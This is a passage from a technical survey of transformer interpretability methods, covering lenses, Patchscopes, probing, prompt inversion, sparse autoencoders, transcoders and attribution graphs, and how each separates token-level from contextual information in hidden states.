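The simplest way to get a contextual part is to subtract the token's embedding from the vector at some layer, as Balogh did for the MLP inputs in GPT-2 Medium. The remainder also includes what earlier MLPs computed from the token alone, which can be a large share. For example, if attention adds nothing and the first MLP turns the embedding $(0, 1)$ into $(0, 3)$, subtraction leaves $(0, 2)$, so two thirds of the vector is labeled contextual even though none of it comes from context. This is plausible because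 the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extended embedding. The "contextual" part in GPT-2 Medium probably still identifies the token quite well, so its slight advantage in predicting where an MLP's nonlinearity is needed doesn't show that context is responsible.

A second problem is that Balogh appears to subtract the embedding from the MLP's input after normalisation. This would explain why the remainder grows only from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23, even though Song and Zhong report that the average length of GPT-2's vectors grows more than a hundredfold across the layers. But normalisation shrinks the embedding's part with the rest of the vector, so subtracting the embedding at full size removes more of it than the input contains.

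This could account for another of the paper's findings. The embedding and the remainder have a cosine of about −0.35, which Balogh takes as a sign that context overwrites the token. Suppose instead that the normalised vector $x$ has nothing to do with the embedding $e$ and is at right angles to it. The remainder $x - e$ then contains $-e$ purely because of the subtraction, and its cosine with the embedding is

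$$\frac{(x - e)\cdot e}{\lVert x - e \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert} = -\frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert x - e \rVert}$$

With those lengths for the remainder and 3.1 for the embedding, this gives −0.49 at layer 1 and −0.32 at layer 23. The measured value lies between the two, so it can be explained without overwriting.

The prediction results are also weaker evidence in other layers than at layer 23. In layer 12, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.575 with the remainder and 0.568 with the embedding, and in layer 1 it reached 0.538 and 0.533. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, whatever the remainder contains.

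Another experiment in the same paper avoids the subtraction. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which replacing the layer-12 MLP with a linear map did the most harm on average, then measured the harm for the same tokens in other texts. The correlation was 0.04 on other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 on fiction. If the need for nonlinearity were a fixed property of tokens, the correlations should have been high. Noise may partly explain why they were low, because a token needed only ten occurrences to qualify and the harm is close to zero at most positions but large at a few. Still, this is better evidence for the role of context than the lengths are.

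A fairer method would be to run the model on each token alone and subtract the vector it produces at the same layer, before normalisation. This would count what early MLPs compute from the token as token-level, although a lone token would still be an unusual input.

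## What can be decoded from the hidden states at each layer

The length of the vector that attention adds at a position shows how much came from other tokens, but not what information it carried. To find that out, researchers decode the hidden states, which are the residual-stream vectors at a given layer. The oldest tool is the probe, which predicts one property from the vector, such as the token at that position or the sense of a word. A probe needs labelled examples and can predict only the property they label, while other tools turn the vector into words.

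### The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It applies the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^\ell)$$

The logit lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The final vector is $x_i^\ell$ plus whatever the remaining layers add, so using the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. If they are far from zero on average, leaving them out distorts every prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this distortion in GPT-Neo-2.7B and found that in most layers, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters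 differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The lens's results also vary between models. In GPT-2, the input token mostly disappears from the top guesses after the first layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the input token is often the top guess in more than half the layers. These results measure only the token-level information that the unembedding matrix picks up, and the vectors may contain more.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, first passes the vector through a linear map and a shift, trained separately for each layer:

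$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x_i^\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell x_i^\ell + b_\ell)$$

The shift $b_\ell$ approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for changes of direction between layers. Suppose a middle layer stores evidence for a next token along $(1, 0)$, and a later layer moves it to $(0, 1)$, the token's output direction. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives the token a score of 0, but the tuned lens can learn the rotation. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. The learned lens also showed the computation that leads from "best" to "worst" six layers earlier than the logit lens did.

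*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top guess was the actual next token in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens.

| Vector decoded | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The first row is a token-only baseline, because the embedding contains only the token and perhaps its position. From the embedding, the tuned lens predicts 3.5% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39% for the whole model. This gap somewhat overstates the role of context. A full table of which tokens tend to follow each token would predict the next token at least as well as a linear map of the embedding, and some of the rise to 9% may come from what the first MLP computes from the token alone.

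In early layers, the tuned lens mostly predicts very frequent tokens. These are reasonable predictions when little context is available, but the pattern could also be an artifact of the lens's training. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested for this by changing how the lens was trained and got the same result.

A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained map with an average derivative. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines it, the matrix for layer $\ell$ is

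$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i^\ell} \sum_{m \ge i} x_m^L\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to $x_i^\ell$ typically affects the final vectors at position $i$ and all later positions. The lens decodes $J_\ell x_i^\ell$ with the usual normalisation and unembedding. Because $J_\ell$ includes effects on later positions, the lens can reveal words the model is likely to produce later, as well as the next token. According to *U-Space* (2026), its readings are clearest from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, and the vectors in the final layers mainly represent the next token. The lens is therefore least suited to the early layers, where the model joins word pieces and first brings in context.

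### Patchscopes and "Diana, Princess of Wales"

Early layers are hard for the other lenses too. Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gets further by having a language model describe the vector in words:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the vector at one position and layer.
2. Run the same model, or a related one, on a different prompt that ends in a placeholder, such as a short list of names with descriptions followed by "x".
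3. Replace the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, inserting each vector at the layer it came from.

| Layer | What the generated text described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
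| 5 | The title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The saved vector comes from the position of "Wales". In the first layers, the description fits only that token. By layer 4, attention has apparently added information from "Princess", and by layer 6 the model identifies the right person from the vector.

The source text can influence the second run only through the saved vector. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the replacement can add facts, so Diana's dates may not have been in the vector. Her name may not have been there either, because a model given only "Princess of Wales" might well produce "Diana". Using a lesser-known title holder would make the test stricter.

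The pattern also held across 200 well-known and 200 obscure names, whose descriptions came closer to Wikipedia's over about the first five layers and then slowly got worse. The decline may be a side effect of the method, because when the replacement happens in a later layer, the generated words can still attend to the original "x" in the layers below.

Patchscopes can also extract specific facts. In GPT-J, a prompt asking for a company's chief executive produced the right name from the company's vector 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained probe. Over 12 such tasks, Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six and worse on one. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because its output counted as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, while the probe was scored on a single prediction. Half the tasks also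 had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

### How long the input token stays recoverable

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether each hidden state in BERT still identifies the token it started from. They trained a linear map from the hidden state back to the input embedding, then picked the nearest match among the tokens of the same text. This found the right token 93% of the time even in the last layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, but choosing among so few candidates is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

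Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, which is close to a rough estimate of 8% from context-mixing ratios. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the one at the same position in 30% of cases. A hidden state can therefore be mostly contextual by this measure and still identify its token.

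In GPT-style models, how long a token stays decodable across the layers depends on whether it is part of a longer word or name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token and its neighbours. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, it fell sharply within the early layers. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes soon fail to recover either "Star" or "Wars".

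One explanation is that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole name, which would fit the evidence on detokenization from weights and interventions. Feucht and colleagues also considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training. But the effect was much weaker for the first and middle tokens of the same names, and sequences from names were about as common in the training data as other sequences.

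The effect is much less reliable for single words. Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score that rises when information about tokens inside a sequence fades between layers 1 and 9, and falls when information about tokens outside the sequence fades. They used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into likely units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 recurring sequences found this way were multi-token words or names, but they accounted for less than 2% of all the multi-token words and names in the articles. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names. Many of the rest were longer phrases, such as "by per capita income".

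### Recovering the whole prompt

Strictly speaking, "erased" information is almost never gone. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token.

The proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

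$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around any point. So $D$ is analytic too, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane. $D$ isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the prompts different vectors, for instance weights with a head that attends from the last position to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors coincide. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this property. The argument doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, or weights rounded to a few bits.

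In a direct comparison of 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two prompts gave the same vector in any layer of any model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

Anyone who has a layer's vectors at every position can recover the text, so storing or transmitting these vectors is in effect storing or transmitting the user's text. The first vector depends only on the first token, so that token can be found by trying candidates until one reproduces the vector. Once the first token is known, the same search on the second vector finds the second token, and so on. In the worst case, this means trying every token in the vocabulary at each position, but using gradients makes the search far shorter. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 small, the method recovered every token, taking 28 seconds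 per prompt on average. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 small. They adjusted a continuous vector until it reproduced the hidden state, then looked for the nearest real tokens. With more optimisation steps and more candidates per position, the share of ten-token prompts recovered perfectly rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. Content words were recovered almost perfectly, and most failures involved common function words. The embeddings of function words lie in crowded regions, so the search easily lands on a neighbour. Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovered all of the same prompts it was tried on, so these failures don't show that context had overwritten the function words.

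*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the result extends to the model's output: almost surely, no two prompts produce the same next-token probabilities.

In principle, the vector at "bank" in the last layer identifies the whole text up to that point. But we can't infer much from this about how the model represents the text, since a difference in the sixth decimal place would be enough to distinguish two texts. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a coarser measurement. They compressed the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B into on/off units and estimated how many bits of information they carry. The estimate rose as more text preceded the token and then levelled off, which took more text in deeper layers. Each layer seems to hold only a limited amount of context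 in this coarse form, even though the exact values still differ for every prompt.

### How much a word's vector varies between sentences

Another approach compares a word's vectors across sentences without decoding them. If the vectors are nearly the same in every sentence, the representation is mostly token-level. In early studies of this kind, around 2019, even unrelated words looked similar because all vectors in a layer have large components in the same directions.

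*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study. It covers ten models, from BERT-base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and 800 words in 16 categories, such as famous people, ordinary first names and everyday objects. Its main claim is that words that carry little information on their own take in more from the context.

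To measure a word's own information, Cho and colleagues put it into 150 queries with fixed answer options, such as a question about the word's gender. If $y_{ij}$ is the distribution of answers to query $i$ with word $j$, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average over all 800 words, the word's information is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{i=1}^{150} \mathrm{JS}\big(y_{ij}, \bar{y}_i\big)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Famous names scored high, as did rarer words in general.

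One study measured how much context a word takes in by putting each word into the same 128 sentence templates and computing the cosine similarity between its 128 vectors at every layer. A low similarity means the vector depends heavily on the sentence. In most models and layers, the vectors of words with more information varied less across the templates.

Many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical, and informative words tend to split into more tokens. The splitting could matter a great deal, because "Curie" in "Marie Curie" always has the same token or tokens before it, and this fixed local context would stabilise its vector. Cho and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the grammatical sentences, and again with only two-token words, and the pattern remained. Word frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation, since the informative words also tended to be rare.

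Cosine similarity creates a further problem, because it measures how much the direction of a vector changes relative to its length. Take a word whose own part is $(1, 0)$, and two contexts that add $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The two resulting vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If the word's own part is $(3, 0)$, the same two contexts give a similarity of

$$\frac{(3, 1) \cdot (3, -1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

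Both words received the same context. If informative words start with longer vectors, they will look more stable even when they receive just as much context.

Cho and colleagues look for the cause in the heads' weights. They split each head's QK and OV circuits into singular vectors, which are pairs of input and output directions with a strength attached:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_n \lambda_n\, q_n k_n^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_n \omega_n\, o_n v_n^\top$$

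A position with vector $x_j$ attracts attention from position $i$ through the terms $\lambda_n (q_n \cdot x_i)(k_n \cdot x_j)$. Before the attention weight scales it, what the head then copies has length

$$\sqrt{\sum_n \omega_n^2\, (v_n \cdot x_j)^2}$$

In Llama 3.2-1B, the vectors of informative words tended to have larger components along the strongest $k$ and $v$ directions, and a sample of heads in Llama 3-8B gave similar results. Informative words should therefore receive more attention and contribute more to the head's output when a head attends to them.

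This is a plausible account of why informative words are good sources. It doesn't directly explain why they would take in less from other words, although a word whose key attracts attention may also attend more to itself. The correlation also has the same weakness as the similarity result, because longer vectors have larger components along almost any direction. Random directions and vectors rescaled to the same length would both be useful comparisons.

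Cho and colleagues also found that the effect of context depends on which word supplies it. They ran two-word sequences, saved the second word's vector, and substituted it for that word's normal vector in other queries. In layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, nouns for people and animals changed the effect of "who" more than that of "which". For one head in layer 11, they interpreted the second pair of singular vectors as linking words like "pumpkin" to holiday names earlier in the text, like "Halloween". Setting that pair's strength to zero disrupted the attention. This result is better evidence than the labels they generated for the directions, because the labelling method, as they acknowledge, can produce convincing descriptions even of random directions.

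### Decodable information may go unused

A probe may decode information that the model never uses. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes this objection to probing especially strong. If every prompt gives a different vector, a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract any property of the prompt, from its topic to whether it has an even number of letters. A probe's success might therefore reflect the power of the probe more than anything about the model.

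Restricting the probe to a linear map helps, because heads and MLPs also begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix, so later components could use the information the probe extracts. Another control gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the probe to predict those labels. If the probe does almost as well on them as on the real labels, it may be memorising words.

The tuned lens avoids part of the problem because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, and information the model ignores doesn't help it do that. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions that most affect the lens from the hidden states tended to change the model's output disproportionately. The Jacobian lens is computed from the model's derivatives, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) still treats what the lens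 decodes as a description, not as evidence that the model uses it.

A probe for a contextual property has to beat one that gets only the token. If nine in ten occurrences of "bank" are financial, a token-only probe reaches 90% by always answering "financial", so 92% from a probe on layer-10 vectors is little evidence that they encode context. If the test set has equal numbers of both senses, the token-only probe drops to 50%, and any accuracy above that has to come from context. Balogh made this comparison with classifiers that predict where an MLP's nonlinearity matters, and classifiers given the whole vector did only slightly better than those given the embedding.

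A detector that judges an entire prompt should be compared with a classifier that sees the prompt's words but none of the model's processing. The token at one position is too weak a baseline, because attention has already brought in information from the other words. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens predictions to detect prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it), often with near-perfect accuracy. But planted instructions often have characteristic wording, so a word-based classifier might catch many of them too. The harmfulness probes that flagged "How to make a bread" show that a high score can mislead when wording and intent are correlated in the test data.

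## Separating token features from contextual features with learned dictionaries

Context-mixing ratios and logit attributions treat the output of a head or an MLP as one quantity. But a single component can do many unrelated jobs, some token-level and some contextual. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using smaller units. Single neurons aren't good units either, because they often mix several concepts. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a separate network to find better units, usually called features.

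### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is that feature's activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping most activations at zero, either with a penalty or by allowing only the $k$ largest. A dictionary for a 768-dimensional stream might have 12,000 features, with 30 active at a time.

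Many features turn out to be token-level, even though this objective has no term for tokens or context. In a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They suspect that the cause is the training data, where some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so learning the frequent ones reduces the total error most. A count of token features therefore reflects word frequency in the training text as well as the model's computation.

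The count also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features from five models and finds that features for a single vocabulary item are concentrated in the first layer. But at comparable scale, they were about 46 times as common in that layer in GemmaScope (dictionaries for Gemma) as in LlamaScope (dictionaries for Llama). The two sets use different rules for deciding which features are active, but they also describe different models, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

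Features in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They also found that features became less general as the dictionary grew.

### A table for the present token

If so many features only identify the present token, one can supply that information directly. The tokenized SAE of Dooms and Wilhelm adds a table $T$ with one learned vector per token:

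$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + T[t]$$

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Lone tokens strongly activated fewer than 5% of the features. In Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original vector.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE |
|---|---|---|
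| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

To see how much the table contributes, they compared each entry with $u_t$, the vector that token $t$ produces when it follows only the opening marker:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{u_t \cdot T[t]}{\lVert u_t \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the table supplies all of $u_t$. In GPT-2 small, the value was about 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.5 in the later ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 0.45 and 0.4. These values are not shares of the variance, and they depend on the starting value used in training, for which Dooms and Wilhelm recommend 0.5. They report that a run from one starting value can settle near 0.3, while a run from another rises towards 0.5 and reaches a better loss. The small decline with depth is therefore weak evidence that deeper layers keep less token-level information.

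The table also captures some of the context in which a token usually appears, not only what the token contributes by itself. If the dictionary had no features, the entry for "bank" that minimised the squared error would be the average vector for "bank" minus the shared bias. That average reflects the mostly financial contexts in which "bank" appears, so the features have to correct for them in "The steep bank was".

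### Features that stay steady

An ordinary SAE treats every position as an independent example. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the fact that the topic of a text usually changes more slowly than its words. It reserves 20% of the features for "high-level" information and trains them to reconstruct the vector as well as they can by themselves. The other 80% help reconstruct what remains.

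A further term in the loss keeps the high-level features steady. Let $z_i$ be their activations at a token in text $i$, and $z_i'$ their activations at the token before it. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $N$ texts in a batch, the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp s(z_i, z_i')}{\sum_j \exp s(z_i, z_j')}$$

plus a mirrored version. The numerator rewards similar activations on neighbouring tokens. The denominator penalises similarity between different texts, since otherwise the features could satisfy the loss by never changing.

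In Pythia-160m, these autoencoders explained 94% of the variance, compared with 95% for ordinary ones. Bhalla and colleagues then trained probes on the autoencoders' activations for exam questions. The probes predicted the subject and the individual question considerably better than probes on other sparse autoencoders, and they predicted parts of speech as well or nearly as well.

The balance shifts with the training setup. These are the changes in probe accuracy in Pythia-160m:

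| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Replace the contrastive term with a simple smoothness penalty | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

A feature can stay active throughout a passage without depending on context. In a passage about plants, "leaves", "roots" and "sunlight" could each activate a botany feature without attention. A feature for the riverbank sense of "bank" may be active at only one position, even though it depends on the earlier word "steep". Bhalla and colleagues found better evidence of context by joining four unrelated texts. Some features stayed active after the text they matched had ended, which the new tokens alone would hardly explain.

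### Predictable and new parts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, divide the vector itself instead of the dictionary. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

where $D$ is a dictionary, $z_{p,t}$ is the part predictable from earlier positions and $z_{n,t}$ is the new part. A small attention layer, trained for this purpose, computes $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted combination of information from earlier positions. An ordinary SAE then encodes what is left. Training minimises

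$$\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{n,t})$$

so the sparsity penalty $\mathcal{R}$ applies only to the new part. On web text in Gemma 2 2B, the two parts together explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best ordinary SAE.

| Measure | Predictable part | New part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's length | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| Variance explained by this part alone | 17% | 66% |

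The rows differ because a component can be large without varying much. In the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the first coordinate accounts for nearly all the length and the second for all the variance. So the 80.5% figure doesn't mean that four fifths of the information is contextual.

The predictable part follows slow changes in the text. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow and fast changes in the model's vectors and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for slow changes and 0.18 for fast ones, while the new part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events.

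A harder test used sequences of words from a random walk on a graph, where only the context shows which words are neighbours. The predictable codes recovered the layout of the graph. For four of its nine nodes, swapping in the predictable code changed the next-token predictions in the way the graph implied, and no other type of code did this. The result for the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat" is less convincing. The predictable codes grouped its words according to the correct reading, with "man" as the verb, but the model hadn't yet processed "the boat" when it reached "man".

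"Predictable" and "new" only roughly match contextual and token-level. The predictable part also depends on the present token, because the present vector provides the query that selects earlier positions. If "bank" has already occurred, the attention layer can retrieve token-level information about "bank", which then counts as predictable. When "bank" first appears after "steep", the contextual riverbank sense may count as new because no earlier vector contained it.

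The two parts also compete during training. In Llama, the new part often suddenly came to dominate, until Lubana and colleagues changed the rule for selecting active features. At about 81% of the model's depth, the predictable part again failed to dominate. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed, but the earlier training failures make this explanation hard to distinguish from another failure of the method.

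### From features to circuits

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP computed it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss for training a transcoder (TC) is $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the transcoder's activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use trained transcoders to trace features back through several layers.

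Within one position, a feature contributes to a later one by the product $a\,(d \cdot f)$ that Golimblevskaia and colleagues later adopted, in which only the activation $a$ depends on the text. For information that arrives from position $j$ through a head, the contribution to a feature with input direction $f$ is

$$A_{ij}\; f^\top W_{OV}\,x_j$$

One can then split $x_j$ into features and repeat the process. In the first layer, the product $f^\top W_E$ shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Eastern European surnames.

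Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method on features without first looking at the texts that activated them. One feature, in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, received strong input from first-layer features for semicolons at its own position. It also received input through attention heads from a year one token back, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons in citations, and the activating texts, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", were consistent with this. The feature therefore depends on both token-level information, the semicolon, and local context, the surrounding citation.

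The training target affects how many features look token-level. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. A plausible reason is that an SAE has to reconstruct everything in the input, including token identity that the MLP may not use.

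Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the head formula to improve automatic descriptions of contextual features. Their method, CircuitLens, finds the earlier tokens that contribute most to a feature and hides the rest of the text before a language model describes the pattern. It also groups examples by the heads and features involved, since the same feature can activate for different reasons.

### Attribution graphs

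Ameisen and colleagues extend this approach to a whole model on one prompt, using cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph connects token embeddings, active features and logits. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen, each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

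An 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In a graph of the model's computation, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" act through attention heads on features that promote the letters D, A and G. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features that promote its first letter.

An edge can combine a direct connection within one position and connections through heads. Because the fixed weights of the direct connections also link features that never occur together, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

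$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This leaves more interpretable connections, but the ranking then depends heavily on the texts used for the averages, and it handles inhibition poorly.

A graph can also place a computation in the wrong layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. If the model reinforces "Copenhagen" through several layers, perhaps with help from features for Denmark, the simpler graph leaves out those later steps.

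Reconstruction errors limit how much of the output researchers can trace. The largest dictionaries left a normalised error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors appear in the graphs as nodes with no inputs, so the graphs can't show whether an error at "bank" came from the token or its context. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to token embeddings and the rest to errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to embeddings. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

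Attribution graphs that freeze attention patterns also don't explain why heads attend to particular tokens. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why any head attended there. Likewise, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but doesn't explain how the model selected 1945.

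### Explaining attention with features

To fill this gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the vectors at both positions as sums of SAE features. If feature $m$ has activation $a_m^i$ at position $i$ and direction $v_m$, the attention score before scaling is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m^i\, a_n^j\; v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

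Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, earlier heads carry information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The mechanism resembles an induction head, but it matches categories as well as particular tokens.

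With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contribute independently. "Mary" in the query matches a feature for "token after Mary" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and steering those features towards another option changed Haiku's answer.

The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and trace only one layer at a time, to avoid the huge number of paths through several layers of heads. This loses an advantage of transcoders, because the MLP steps are no longer linear and the resulting attributions may apply only to the prompt in question.

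Other researchers look for features in a head's own matrices. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that cause heads to attend to particular tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tests whether a head's singular vectors correspond to features. When the relevant features were present, a few singular vectors explained most of the difference in attention. In Pythia, this pattern emerged during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the vectors. Some heads showed it only weakly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces for semantic categories and for binding related items, without training a dictionary.

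Researchers can also train the model to use fewer attention connections. In a model trained this way, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how features for "large" lead to the prediction "small" in a prompt about opposites. Five query–key pairs in late layers together accounted for 80% of the attribution, and all of them ran from the same earlier token to the last one. These connections are far easier to inspect than an ordinary model's attention, but this is one example, and the extra training may have changed how the model finds the opposite.

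## Removing and swapping components in trained models

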